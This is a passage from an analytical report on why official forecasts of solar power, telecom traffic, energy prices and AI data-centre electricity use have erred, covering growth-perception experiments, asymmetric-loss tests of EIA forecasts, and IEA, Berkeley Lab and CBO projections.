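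The bias fits projections of solar installations better. Suppose yearly additions grow by 27% a year, as they did in the five years to 2017. With α set to 1, a person with a β of 0.20 would project growth of 5% a year. A person with a β of 0.04 would project 1%, which is close to the flat line that the IEA published.

### Changing the question or the chart

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested whether different wording would reduce the bias. They told 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or engineering, that a country had 974 infections. Each student saw the growth expressed as either a percentage or a doubling time. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million.

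| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share underestimating growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days to 1 million | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days to 1 million | 30 | 30 | 21% |

The median answer of 15,000 has a log error of −4.2. Adding the first day's increase 30 times would give only about 8,600, so the typical student allowed for some compounding, but far too little.

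The last wording may have worked partly because its numbers were convenient. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand and, at three days each, take 30 days. But doubling times also helped with slower growth of 9% a day, reducing the share of students who underestimated the number of cases from 65% to 41%. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports the same answers from the same groups, so it is not a replication.

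The students showed the bias even when they knew about it. In other experiments, teaching sometimes reduced the bias and sometimes made almost no difference.

Logarithmic charts, on which steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, are a more familiar remedy. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. On ordinary charts people guessed too low, especially when the vertical axis extended to 10,000, as it might if the chart also showed a worse outbreak. On logarithmic charts their guesses were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day. For the three fastest, guesses on logarithmic charts were clearly better only when compared with those on ordinary charts with the extended axis.

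Growth slowed over time in all these epidemics, so anyone who drew a straight line on the logarithmic chart would have guessed too high. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from two errors cancelling out. Forecasters who rely on such charts could overestimate growth, the opposite of the laboratory mistake, by extending a straight line when growth is about to slow.

### From the laboratory to the agency

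Unlike the students, who had no tools and knew that growth would continue, an agency forecaster can calculate compound growth with a spreadsheet but has to decide how long the growth will last. The IEA, for example, correctly extended the 27% growth trend in solar additions but rejected the result as implausible. Poor intuition could still have influenced that decision, since a correct figure looks absurd to someone who expects a much lower one, but none of these experiments tested how people react to a correct calculation.

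Tools also help only when people realise they need them. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic was hardly related to how much it would improve their answers. That matters less in an agency where everyone uses a model, but staff may still rely on intuition to choose the model's growth limits or judge its results.

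Review by colleagues may reduce overconfidence. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks to ecosystem services in New Zealand bays* reports that ecologists gave wider ranges after a workshop than before it. Wider ranges are not necessarily more accurate, and some of the change could have come from answering a second time. Review also helps little if the reviewers share the forecaster's assumptions. Wiser and colleagues warn that experts may rely on the same few studies and people.

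Feedback probably matters more than subject expertise. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links overconfidence to how often people learn whether they were right, and notes that weather forecasters' probabilities are particularly reliable. It also cites a group of practised amateurs who appear to have beaten infectious disease specialists on several pandemic forecasts. Weather forecasters get results the next day, but people who forecast costs five years ahead may have changed jobs by the time the results arrive.

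Overconfidence is a plausible reason why none of the 2,905 solar cost projections included the faster declines that the trend made likely. Anchoring on the latest value is consistent with the IEA's flat forecasts. Neither the surveys nor the experiments explain why the mobile data forecasts were too high, because people who underestimate compounding would have guessed too low.

Misperception is also a weak explanation for errors that continued after critics had pointed them out in print. Awareness of the bias did not help the Swiss students, but they had to answer by intuition. An agency that knows its assumed growth rate has been too low for ten years can raise it.

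Forecasters may also expect rapid change but hesitate to say so. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk getting "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast. Researchers cannot easily tell from a survey whether experts are being cautious in this way or sincerely believe that costs will fall slowly. In the 2020 wind survey, the researchers promised not to link answers to names, which should have made bold estimates safer. The typical expert still expected costs to fall at about the old long-term rate. Agency staff do not have this protection when they publish an official outlook.

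## Evidence on incentives

A forecaster who would suffer more for forecasting too high than too low has a reason to aim low. There is plenty of evidence that forecasters face such pressures, but much less that these pressures changed published forecasts.

### When a biased forecast is rational

Suppose that overshooting costs a forecaster four times as much per gigawatt as undershooting, an example of asymmetric loss. Raising the forecast by one gigawatt costs 4 if the outcome turns out lower than the forecast and saves 1 if it turns out higher. If F is the probability that the outcome is lower, raising the forecast pays as long as

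4 × F < 1 × (1 − F)

This holds until F reaches 0.2, so the best forecast is the 20th percentile, which the outcome has a one in five chance of falling below.

If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a natural-log scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 20th percentile is e^(−0.84 × 0.5), or 66%, of the median. A forecaster whose private median is 100 GW should therefore publish 66 GW. This biased forecast will be too low four times out of five, but it is rational because any other figure would bring a larger loss on average. The table shows the best forecast as a share of the median in other cases.

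| Cost of overshooting relative to undershooting | Log standard deviation 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 92% | 81% | 65% |
| Four times | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Nine times | 77% | 53% | 28% |

The bias grows with uncertainty, and fast-improving technologies are the hardest to predict. If an agency were equally cautious about every technology, its forecasts would therefore be slightly too low for coal plants and far too low for solar panels.

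Caution alone would have to be extreme to explain the largest errors. The IEA's 2010 projection of solar capacity in 2017 had a log error of −1.55. If overshooting is four times as bad as undershooting and the standard deviation is 0.5, caution explains an error of only −0.42. If the IEA's modellers had privately regarded the actual outcome as the median, they would have had to consider overshooting about 1,000 times as bad as undershooting. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the ratio falls to about 15. The modellers more likely sincerely expected much less solar power than the world built, whatever caution they added.

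### Inferring a forecaster's loss from the errors

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, reverse this reasoning. They assume that the forecaster made the best possible forecasts and ask what loss would explain the errors. For an error of size |e|, the loss is

(1 − α) × |e|^p if the forecast was too high

α × |e|^p if the forecast was too low

The loss is proportional to the error when p = 1 and to its square when p = 2. When α = 0.5, overshooting and undershooting by the same amount produce equal losses. When α = 0.2, overshooting produces four times the loss of undershooting by the same amount.

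In the simplest version, with p = 1, the estimate of α is the share of forecasts that were too high, so four out of twenty gives an estimate of 0.2. With p = 2, the estimate is the share of the total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high.

This first step cannot show that the forecaster was rational, because an incompetent forecaster with four overestimates in twenty would get the same α. The second step uses facts the forecaster knew at the time, such as the previous error. A rational forecaster with an α of 0.2 should overestimate a fifth of the time, whether the previous forecast was too high or too low. If the known facts predict when overestimates occur, no single α fits, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the forecaster used the available information well.

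*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) applied the test to 108 professional forecasters of US economic growth, 90 of whom had been too low on average. When symmetric loss was assumed, the test rejected rationality for nearly 30% of them. Allowing asymmetric loss cut this to about 5%, roughly what chance would produce, and the asymmetry needed was modest. But the researchers warn that with so few forecasts per person, the test may miss real irrationality. In FORRT's database of replications, *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* lists one re-examination of the method, which used European economic forecasts. It largely upheld the earlier conclusions but found that the European Commission's implied loss had become more symmetric.

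The test would be of little use on EIA's solar projections. All 88 projections for three or more years ahead in the 2007 to 2017 editions were too low, so the estimate of α would be zero. Taken literally, this means that EIA would have accepted an underestimate of any size to avoid the smallest overestimate.

### Three tests of EIA's forecasts

Three studies have applied this approach to EIA forecasts, but none covers solar power, wind power or the cost of a technology. *The Rationality of EIA Forecasts under Symmetric and Asymmetric Loss* (Auffhammer, 2005) uses the annual outlooks. *Testing the rationality of DOE's energy price forecasts under asymmetric loss preferences* (Mamatzakis and Koutsomanoli-Filippaki, 2014) uses EIA's short-term price forecasts. *Asymmetry and Interdependence when Evaluating U.S. Energy Information Administration Forecasts* (Garratt, Petrella and Zhang, 2022)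 uses forecasts of the world oil market.

| Study | Period and horizon | Overestimates seem costlier for | Underestimates seem costlier for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auffhammer | 1985–2003, up to one year ahead | Economic growth, electricity sales | Coal and electricity prices, energy used per dollar of GDP |
| Mamatzakis and Koutsomanoli-Filippaki | 1997–2009, up to five quarters ahead | Most energy prices, above all coal | None consistently |
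| Garratt and colleagues | 1983–2019, up to six quarters ahead | World oil demand and supply | Direction for oil prices changes over time |

The first two studies found opposite biases in EIA's coal price forecasts, which were usually too high in Auffhammer's data and too low in the later data. The simpler explanation is that coal prices changed direction and the forecasters were slow to notice, though they may instead have begun to worry more about forecasting too high than too low. For coal one quarter ahead, even the best-fitting asymmetric loss fails the second step of the test, so the forecasters were probably neglecting information they had.

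Mamatzakis and Koutsomanoli-Filippaki estimate an average α of about 0.34 across six kinds of energy price, which weights overestimates about twice as heavily as underestimates. They call this irrational optimism. But asymmetric loss is not irrational in itself, and forecasts made while energy prices were climbing would tend to be too low even if forecasters weighted both errors equally.

Garratt and colleagues also found that the bias changed direction over time. Until the late 1990s and again after 2010, EIA underestimated oil demand and supply and overestimated prices. In the decade before the 2008–09 recession, it underestimated prices and somewhat overestimated demand. All these forecasts could be rational under an asymmetric loss function if the asymmetry changed over time and the loss from an error in one quantity depended on the errors in the others. But almost any record could be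 rationalized with a loss function this flexible, so the explanation is weak without independent evidence that the forecasters' interests changed when the bias did.

When judged by squared error, EIA's oil forecasts generally beat a random walk, which predicts no change. But under the loss function that makes the forecasts look rational, they do not beat it by a statistically significant margin.

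### How EIA's staff choose the figures

Auffhammer also asked EIA's modellers how they produced the annual outlook. Separate staff look after each part of the model, meet to discuss their assumptions and then revise their own parts. Later drafts go to more senior officials, but the modellers said they largely chose which forecasts to release. Auffhammer concluded that any asymmetric loss probably belonged to individual modellers, not to the agency or its leaders. He raises political pressure as a possible explanation but presents no evidence of it.

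The test can easily suggest a motive that nobody had, as it did for EIA's forecasts of energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. EIA overestimated energy intensity in about seven years out of eight, so the test made it seem that EIA considered an underestimate at least seven times as bad as an overestimate. (One sentence of the paper reverses this ratio, contradicting its own tables.) The overestimates came from low GDP forecasts rather than from a fear that underestimates would leave the country short of fuel. EIA calculated energy intensity by dividing its forecast of energy use, which showed no clear bias, by its forecast of GDP, which was usually too low. The GDP forecast came from an outside consultancy, and EIA's staff adjusted it after looking at other published forecasts.

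The direction of these errors also depended on the forecast horizon. Auffhammer cites a study by O'Neill and Desai which found that EIA's long-term forecasts were consistently too high for GDP and too low for energy intensity. If officials feared overestimating growth, that fear should probably have affected their long-term forecasts too.

The Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 gives EIA considerable protection from political interference by letting its head publish technical forecasts without the approval of other officials in the department. EIA still has an incentive to keep assuming current law in its forecasts. The practice gives legislators a baseline, but it also spares staff from guessing how Congress will vote, which would be awkward for an agency that Congress funds. EIA states the assumption openly, so readers can allow for it.

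Pressure from the White House is a poor explanation for the low solar projections. The editions from 2007 to 2017 projected too little solar under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama, although Obama's administration promoted renewable energy much more actively.

### The IEA and its member governments

Western governments founded the IEA in 1974, after the oil crisis of 1973, to coordinate their response to shortages. Its members are still governments, which send officials to sit on its governing board and pay most of its budget through required and voluntary contributions. These arrangements give governments a way to influence the agency, but they are not evidence that any government has used it to change a projection.

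The agency's founding purpose suggests one plausible asymmetric loss. If the agency overestimates a new source of energy, its members may invest too little in other supplies and run short, whereas underestimating the source would lead only to some wasted investment. This fits the low projections for solar panels, but not the high ones for nuclear power, carbon capture and solar thermal plants, which would also have left members short. Teske's findings might suggest a desire to protect the fossil fuel industry, but that motive does not easily explain the high nuclear projections either, since reactors compete with coal and gas.

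The clearest documented dispute is over the Current Policies Scenario, which the IEA dropped from its outlook in 2020 and restored in November 2025. In March 2024 two senior Republicans in Congress, John Barrasso and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, accused the agency of neglecting energy security to promote the energy transition. In July 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would either reform the agency or leave it. Oil demand is still growing in 2050 in the restored scenario but peaks around 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario.

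The pressure was public, and the scenario returned four months after Wright's threat. Critics reasonably infer that the pressure caused the return. Another explanation is that the United States was abandoning climate policies in 2025, which made a scenario that included only measures already in law more useful. The IEA also kept its net-zero scenario, including in 2026, although its American critics disliked it.

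Restoring a scenario also differs from changing a forecast, because the scenario's assumptions are public and the IEA does not present it as a forecast. Political influence would be more serious in the agency's five-year renewables forecasts, but the reasons it gave for cutting its US forecast in October 2025 would have led an independent forecaster to cut it too. Internal records showing when and why the staff decided to restore the scenario would be much better evidence than the timing.

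### Equipment makers and independent firms

Telecom forecasts allow a more direct comparison, because organisations with different interests predicted the same quantity. The ITU's *Assessment of the global mobile broadband deployments and forecasts* (2011) collected forecasts of world mobile traffic up to 2015. The two highest came from the equipment makers Cisco and Alcatel-Lucent, and the two lowest from the research firms Informa and Analysys Mason. In the FCC's set of three forecasts, Cisco's was again higher than those of two research firms.

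Mehta and Musey point out that equipment makers gain when governments give mobile operators more spectrum, because operators then buy new equipment to use it. This is the best evidence in the telecom record that interests affect forecasts, but it rests on only a few forecasts, and Cisco's is in both sets. A company may also forecast high because it hears mainly from its fastest-growing customers. The ranking alone does not show who was biased, because the research firms' forecasts could have been too low.

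Mehta and Musey acknowledge that research firms have interests too, since many sell their work to the industry. Musey, who runs Summit Ridge Group, a consultancy in this field, also has an interest in the article's recommendation that governments rely mainly on independent research firms. Mehta and Musey state that nobody paid them for the article.

They distinguish between optimism bias, which is sincere, and strategic misrepresentation, in which forecasters exaggerate because they stand to gain. They say deliberate misrepresentation is possible with billions of dollars at stake, but that they do not mean to accuse anyone of it. They report that the four largest US mobile operators spent $37.3 million in 2013 to influence lawmakers and the FCC. That spending covered many subjects, including taxes and cybersecurity. It shows that the operators cared about policy, but it does not show that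 they altered a traffic forecast.

Mehta and Musey argue that purely technical faults should have faded over time and produced as many underestimates as overestimates. Both claims are doubtful, because a model with too high a growth rate will keep producing overestimates until somebody changes the rate, whatever the modeller's motives.

### How industry figures became official

Regulators had practical reasons to use outside forecasts. According to Mehta and Musey, they often lacked the staff, time or money to make their own. Citing market forecasts also let them suggest that the industry agreed, which made challenges to their data less likely. A regulator could therefore have preferred industry figures without wishing to favour industry.

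When the ITU reviewed the traffic estimates it had published in 2005, it took both the actual traffic and a newer forecast from Cisco's report. For 2015 to 2020, its only source was the UMTS Forum, an industry association, which expected networks to carry 127 exabytes in 2020. By the end of 2021, judging from Ericsson's figures, they were carrying that much about every seven weeks. The forum's forecast was far too low, even though its members would have gained from a high one.

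Caveats disappeared as the figures moved from one document to the next. The ITU warned that the UMTS Forum's figure for 2025 was for information only, because the underlying model was not designed to go past 2020. A planner who needs a single number can easily drop such a warning. The FCC's goal of 500 MHz of new spectrum, which the White House adopted in 2010, relied heavily on outside estimates. According to Mehta and Musey, the goal still guided policy four years later, though the market had changed substantially. CTIA, the American mobile industry's trade body, cited both Cisco and the ITU when it warned of a spectrum "crisis". The ITU had used Cisco's figures, but a reader could have taken the two as independent authorities.

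Cisco also borrowed from others, listing the ITU, CTIA, national regulators and several research firms among its sources. Using many sources is good practice, but when forecasters share data, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Imitation among forecasters

Forecasters may also copy each other because being wrong alone hurts their reputations more than being wrong with everyone else. Elliott and colleagues cite economic models in which forecasters mainly want clients to think they are skilled, and so report their private information with bias. These models show that imitation can be rational, but they don't show that any particular agency does it.

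EIA's GDP forecasts are a documented case of something close to imitation. EIA staff adjusted the consultancy's forecast after comparing it with others, a method that Auffhammer heard described as "looking over our shoulder". The adjusted forecast was still usually too low, but slightly less so than the three others in Auffhammer's comparison. Comparing forecasts is a sensible way to catch mistakes, and averaging several often improves accuracy. Imitation becomes harmful when forecasters discard good evidence of their own because it disagrees with the consensus. A researcher would need the forecasters' first drafts as well as their published figures to detect this.

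### Few forecasters publish their mistakes

Kelly, a market forecaster as well as an ITU official, said in 1996 that tables comparing forecasts with outcomes were rare because "no one likes to admit to being wrong". The paper ends with the hope that not too many of the forecasters' clients are listening. Without such tables, clients cannot tell careful forecasters from careless ones, and forecasters lose little by repeating an error.

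Mehta and Musey found that Cisco left only the latest edition of its forecast easy to reach on its website and named no authors. Cisco may have had an innocent reason, such as avoiding confusion between editions, but this made editions harder to compare and old errors harder to find.

In 2002 and 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action against ten brokerage firms after regulators found that their analysts had exaggerated companies' prospects. Regulators were concerned that the analysts did this to please the firms' banking clients. The settlement required research reports to show the firm's past recommendations on the stock. Mehta and Musey suggest that spectrum forecasters should publish their records in a similar way, though they admit that it is hard to measure whether this makes forecasts more accurate.

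The ITU examined its own forecasting record in a 2011 report and found that actual traffic was more than five times some of the estimates from 2005 and had already passed some of those for 2020. According to one estimate, data traffic would catch up with voice traffic in 2015, but it had overtaken voice by 2009. The ITU then replaced the old estimates with new ones from industry, without reporting how accurate those forecasters had been.

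EIA regularly publishes reviews of its outlooks, yet its solar projections stayed too low for years. Part of the problem may have been how the reviews measured error. Auffhammer noted that EIA averaged the errors in its forecasts of a given year across all editions, mixing forecasts made one year ahead with others made many years ahead. Such an average can hide a consistent bias in the long-range forecasts.

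### Telling incentives from method

If incentives cause a bias, the bias should change when the forecaster's interests change and the method stays the same. The telecom record offers a rough test. Equipment makers wanted to sell equipment both in 1995, when their subscriber forecasts were too low, and in 2011, when they gave the highest traffic forecasts, so that general motive cannot explain both. The political fight over spectrum grew between those years, which may have given makers a new reason to forecast high, but they were also forecasting traffic instead of subscribers and using a different method. A cleaner test would compare the forecasts one company gave regulators with those it used to plan its own factories.

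Repeating an error after it has been pointed out is weaker evidence that incentives are responsible. It makes ignorance less likely, but habit, a shortage of staff and a wish to keep editions comparable can all preserve a bad assumption. The IEA was still projecting flat solar additions in 2018, three years after the Energy Watch Group had criticised such projections. The agency may have had something to lose from a higher figure, but its modellers may equally have believed that the boom was about to end.

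By contrast, EIA updated its cost inputs after critics complained, and its solar forecast errors then shrank. Its legal mandate and funding had not changed, so criticism was enough to overcome whatever had kept the old inputs in place. But public criticism also strengthens the incentive to avoid forecasting too low, so EIA may have been responding to that incentive.

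## Government forecasts of AI

Public bodies have forecast how much electricity AI will use and how much it will add to economic growth, but they have made few testable predictions about its future abilities. Electricity offers the best test, because people were forecasting how much of it computers would use long before the current AI boom, and some of those forecasts were for years that have now passed.

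### Half the grid by 2009

The most notorious forecast came from outside government, in a May 1999 Forbes article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used about 8% of US electricity, and all computers and chips about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the dispute that followed.

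These numbers were hard to reconcile. Huber and Mills wrote that total electricity use was growing by about 3% a year. If that growth had continued while computers went from 13% to 50% of the total, all other uses would have had to shrink by 23% in ten years.

The starting figures were also wrong. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues checked the report behind the article in *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"* (1999) and found some inputs more than ten times too high. Their corrections cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of the US total. Mills defended the original figures before a House subcommittee in February 2000. Koomey replied in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) that all office, telecom and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, even counting the power needed to manufacture it.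 Mills had assumed that a PC and monitor drew 1,000 watts, but measurements showed 150 to 200. Growth in electricity sales had also slowed since 1995, just as internet use took off.

Much of the error was therefore in the starting level. Huber and Mills expected the digital share to grow 3.8-fold, to 50%. The same growth from 3% would have given about 12%. They also repeated the false claim that web traffic was doubling every three months.

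The forecast's deadline passed in 2009. *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010* (Koomey, 2011) reports that US data centres used between 1.7% and 2.2% of the country's electricity in 2010. That leaves out office and home computers, but for the forecast to be right, these would have had to use more than twenty times as much electricity as the data centres.

Mills wrote the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, and used it to argue against restrictions on coal. The sponsor benefited from a high figure, but that does not show that Mills adjusted the numbers to produce one.

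### An overestimate, then an underestimate

Official forecasters made smaller mistakes, some too high and some too low. Electricity use by US data centres doubled between 2000 and 2005. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Congress a forecast for 2010 that was significantly too high. Koomey estimated that use rose by about 36% between 2005 and 2010, so anyone who had expected another doubling would have been 47% too high.

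The next forecast was too low. In 2016, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) expected data centers' electricity use to grow slowly through 2020, even as the number of servers rose to 40% above its 2010 level (Berkeley Lab, 2016). Electricity use stayed flat in their main scenario and fell in scenarios with more efficient equipment. But in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate that use rose from about 60 TWh in 2016 to 76 TWh in 2018, above every 2016 scenario. They attribute this to the growth of AI, which needs servers with power-hungry graphics chips. The 2016 report also started from a figure for 2014 that now looks too high, so it must have underestimated growth by more than the gap in 2018 suggests.

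Neither miss is good evidence of poor judgement. A planner in 2007 who extended the recent trend would have forecast another doubling, and one in 2016 would have forecast a flat line. Both trends broke soon afterwards, the first because companies moved their computing into large, efficient facilities and the second because they began buying a new kind of hardware.

AI's electricity demand is hard to forecast because the number of tasks is rising very fast while the energy used per task is falling very fast. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres still rose by 50% in 2025. If all that electricity had gone to the same kinds of task as the year before, the number of tasks would have had to grow fifteenfold. A forecaster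 who predicted this growth exactly but expected efficiency to improve eightfold instead of tenfold would have forecast 25% too much electricity use. The kinds of task also change, and having a model reason at length or work as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

### The forecasts of 2024 to 2026

Since the start of 2024, the IEA and Berkeley Lab have each published a series of forecasts of data centre electricity use. In January 2024, the IEA forecast that global use would rise from 460 TWh in 2022 to just over 800 TWh in 2026, within a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh (quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024*, 2024). It expected US use to rise from 200 to almost 260 TWh over the same period, according to S&P Global (2024). The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, published in April 2025, forecasts global use of about 945 TWh in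 2030. The newest US figures are in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the June 2026 update of Berkeley Lab's work.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Latest evidence | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | EPA | US use in 2010 | Significantly lower than forecast | Yes, too high |
| 2016 | Berkeley Lab | Flat US use to 2020 | 2018 already above every scenario | Yes, too low |
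| January 2024 | IEA | World, just over 800 TWh in 2026, including cryptocurrency | 485 TWh in 2025, data centres only | Almost due, but the definition changed |
| January 2024 | IEA | US, almost 260 TWh in 2026 | About 300 TWh in Berkeley Lab's model | Almost due, probably too low |
| December 2024 | Berkeley Lab | US, 325–580 TWh in 2028 | 192 TWh in 2024 | No |
| April 2025 | IEA | World, 945 TWh in 2030 | 485 TWh in 2025 | No |
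| April 2026 | IEA | World, 950 TWh in 2030 | None yet | No |
| June 2026 | Berkeley Lab | US, 649 TWh in 2030, range 521–843 | None yet | No |

The IEA's world forecast of 800 TWh for 2026 covered cryptocurrency mining as well as data centres, so comparing it with data centre use alone makes it look much too high. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and, on the agency's current outlook, will use about 560 TWh in 2026. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024* reports that when the IEA later counted data centres alone, it put their use in 2022 at 240 to 340 TWh instead of 460.

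The forecast would be right if cryptocurrency used about 240 TWh in 2026, which is possible. Shehabi and colleagues cite an EIA estimate that US miners used about 70 TWh in 2023, and they assume that the US has about 35% of the world's Bitcoin mining. These figures imply about 200 TWh worldwide, which would bring the 2026 total to 760 TWh and make the forecast only about 5% too high. EIA's estimate is higher than Berkeley Lab's own best estimate, so the true error may be larger, but much of the apparent gap comes from the change in definition.

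The IEA's forecast that US data centres would use 260 TWh in 2026 was probably too low. Smith and colleagues estimate that they used 192 TWh in 2024, and their model projects growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, to about 300 TWh. Against that projection, the IEA's forecast has a log error of about −0.15. The IEA's starting point also seems to have been too high, since its figure for 2022 exceeds Berkeley Lab's for 2023. It underestimated growth, as it did with solar power, but the high starting point offset part of the error.

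### Slower growth from the first year

Between April 2025 and April 2026, the IEA raised its forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 only from 945 to 950 TWh, even though the AI boom intensified over that year. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026.

As in the agency's old solar projections, growth in the new forecast slows as soon as the forecast period begins. Total use grew by 17% in 2025, but the forecast implies just over 14% a year from then on. The slowdown is sharper for AI-focused data centres, whose use the IEA expects to triple between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of 25% a year, half the 2025 rate.

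The similarity is limited. Extending the 17% rate to 2030 gives about 1,060 TWh, only 12% more than the IEA's figure, whereas the solar trend was several times higher than the projections. The agency also gives specific physical reasons for a slowdown. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of slides for a conference in June, lists waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027 and thinks demand could exceed its forecast after 2030. If shortages are the constraint, growth should pick up as they ease, so the IEA's explanation can be tested as well as its forecast.

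Berkeley Lab expects much faster growth than the IEA. Its main case for the United States in 2030 is 649 TWh, compared with about 430 TWh in the IEA's 2025 report. Combining Berkeley Lab's forecast for the United States with the IEA's for the rest of the world gives a world total of about 1,170 TWh. Smith and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies will buy.

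Those assumptions are shaky. Recent market forecasts of how many AI chips will ship in 2030 are as low as half the earlier ones, but revenue forecasts have risen because makers are selling fewer, more powerful chips. Smith and colleagues had only worldwide shipment figures for custom-designed AI chips and assumed that every chip goes to the United States. Their estimate would be too high if companies install many of these chips abroad.

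Forecasters also had to guess utilisation, the average share of a server's capacity in use. In 2024 Berkeley Lab assumed 40% for servers answering users' requests. After talking to industry experts, the team cut this to about the level of ordinary company servers, reaching 20% by 2030. If utilisation is 10 percentage points higher than the revised assumption, and idle servers draw 30% of their rated power instead of 20%, projected electricity use in 2030 rises by a fifth, to 782 TWh.

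### Outcomes that nobody meters

Nobody meters all the data centres in the United States, so forecasts of their electricity use cannot be checked against a direct count, as solar forecasts could. Berkeley Lab estimates past use the same way as future use, multiplying the number of machines by their estimated power draw and adding cooling and other overheads. Its estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 is at the low end of the range it gave in December 2024, partly because market analysts have since reduced their count of chips shipped in 2023 and 2024. Such revisions can change a forecast's apparent accuracy years later, even though the electricity used has not changed.

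It also means a fault in the model could go unnoticed. If Berkeley Lab has the idle power of AI servers wrong, its forecasts and its estimates of the outcome will be wrong in the same direction, and the forecasts will look more accurate than they are. The IEA judged that growth in 2025 was in line with its projections, but it too was comparing them with its own estimate. Records from utilities or the companies would be a much better check.

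The errors so far do not show systematic bias. Of the two official forecasts whose target dates have clearly passed, one was too high and the other too low, and extrapolating a simple trend would have been wrong both times. The IEA's two forecasts for 2026 share an author, a date and a target year, so they add little more than one observation. Neither body has repeated an error after its forecast failed. Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast missed the rise of AI, but the range it published in 2024 allowed for growth of 13% to 27% a year, which included the previous five years' rate of 18%. That is a clear improvement on the solar cost projections of the early 2010s, none of which allowed for the trend. Five-year forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 cannot be checked until 2029 and 2030, and a proper test for bias would need several more after those.

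### One percent of output

Forecasts of AI's economic effect are newer and will be harder to score. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the economic forecasts that the US Congress uses for its budget. Like EIA, CBO assumes that current laws generally stay in place. But it also aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so its figures are closer to true forecasts than EIA's projections are.

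CBO's usual method responds slowly to a new technology. As of July 2025, the agency based its forecast of long-run growth in total factor productivity (the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain) on a weighted average of the past 25 years (Betz 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). If productivity growth doubled from 1% to 2% a year, an equally weighted 25-year average would rise only to 1.2% after five years.

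To deal with this, CBO adds separate estimates for anything that departs strongly from the past 25 years. Betz gave examples that included immigration, research spending and auctions of radio spectrum, but not AI. Six months later, in its January forecast, CBO (2026) credited generative AI with supporting growth in 2027 and 2028 but didn't say by how much. In February, the agency said it expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than without AI, Fortune (2026) reported, which could be worth several hundred billion dollars. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, this comes from an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

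| Date | CBO's treatment of AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Not among Betz's examples | No forecast to score |
| January 2026 | Supports growth in 2027–28, no number | Too vague to score |
| February 2026 | Adds 0.1 points a year, or 1% of output by 2036 | Ten years too early |

Even in 2036 it will be hard to tell whether CBO was right, because nobody can observe an American economy without AI. Productivity growth also varies a great deal from year to year. If annual growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the years are independent, the ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.3 points, three times the effect CBO expects. Productivity data could eventually show that the forecast was far too low if growth rose sharply, but they could hardly distinguish an effect of 0.1 points from none. Surveys of how many businesses use AI will not show whether the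 forecast was right either, since a firm can adopt a tool and gain little from it.

In its February summary, CBO (2026) says growth after 2026 will be generally the same as it projected a year earlier, because the gain from AI and other changes roughly offsets slower growth in the labour force. It expects the economy to grow by 1.8% a year through 2036, while the Trump administration expects 3.0%. At those rates, the economy would be about 12% larger after ten years under the administration's forecast than under CBO's. The two forecasts differ over much more than AI, so even if one proves clearly more accurate, that would be weak evidence that its forecasters had judged AI better.

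Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, has a longer record on productivity, and its forecasts have mostly been too high. Since its creation in 2010, it has repeatedly expected productivity growth to recover from the financial crisis, and the recovery has repeatedly fallen short. In November 2025 it cut its forecast for underlying productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1.0% a year. This record gives it good reason to be cautious about the growth promised from AI. That caution could still be a mistake, because the earlier errors concerned a return to normal growth, not the effect of a new technology.

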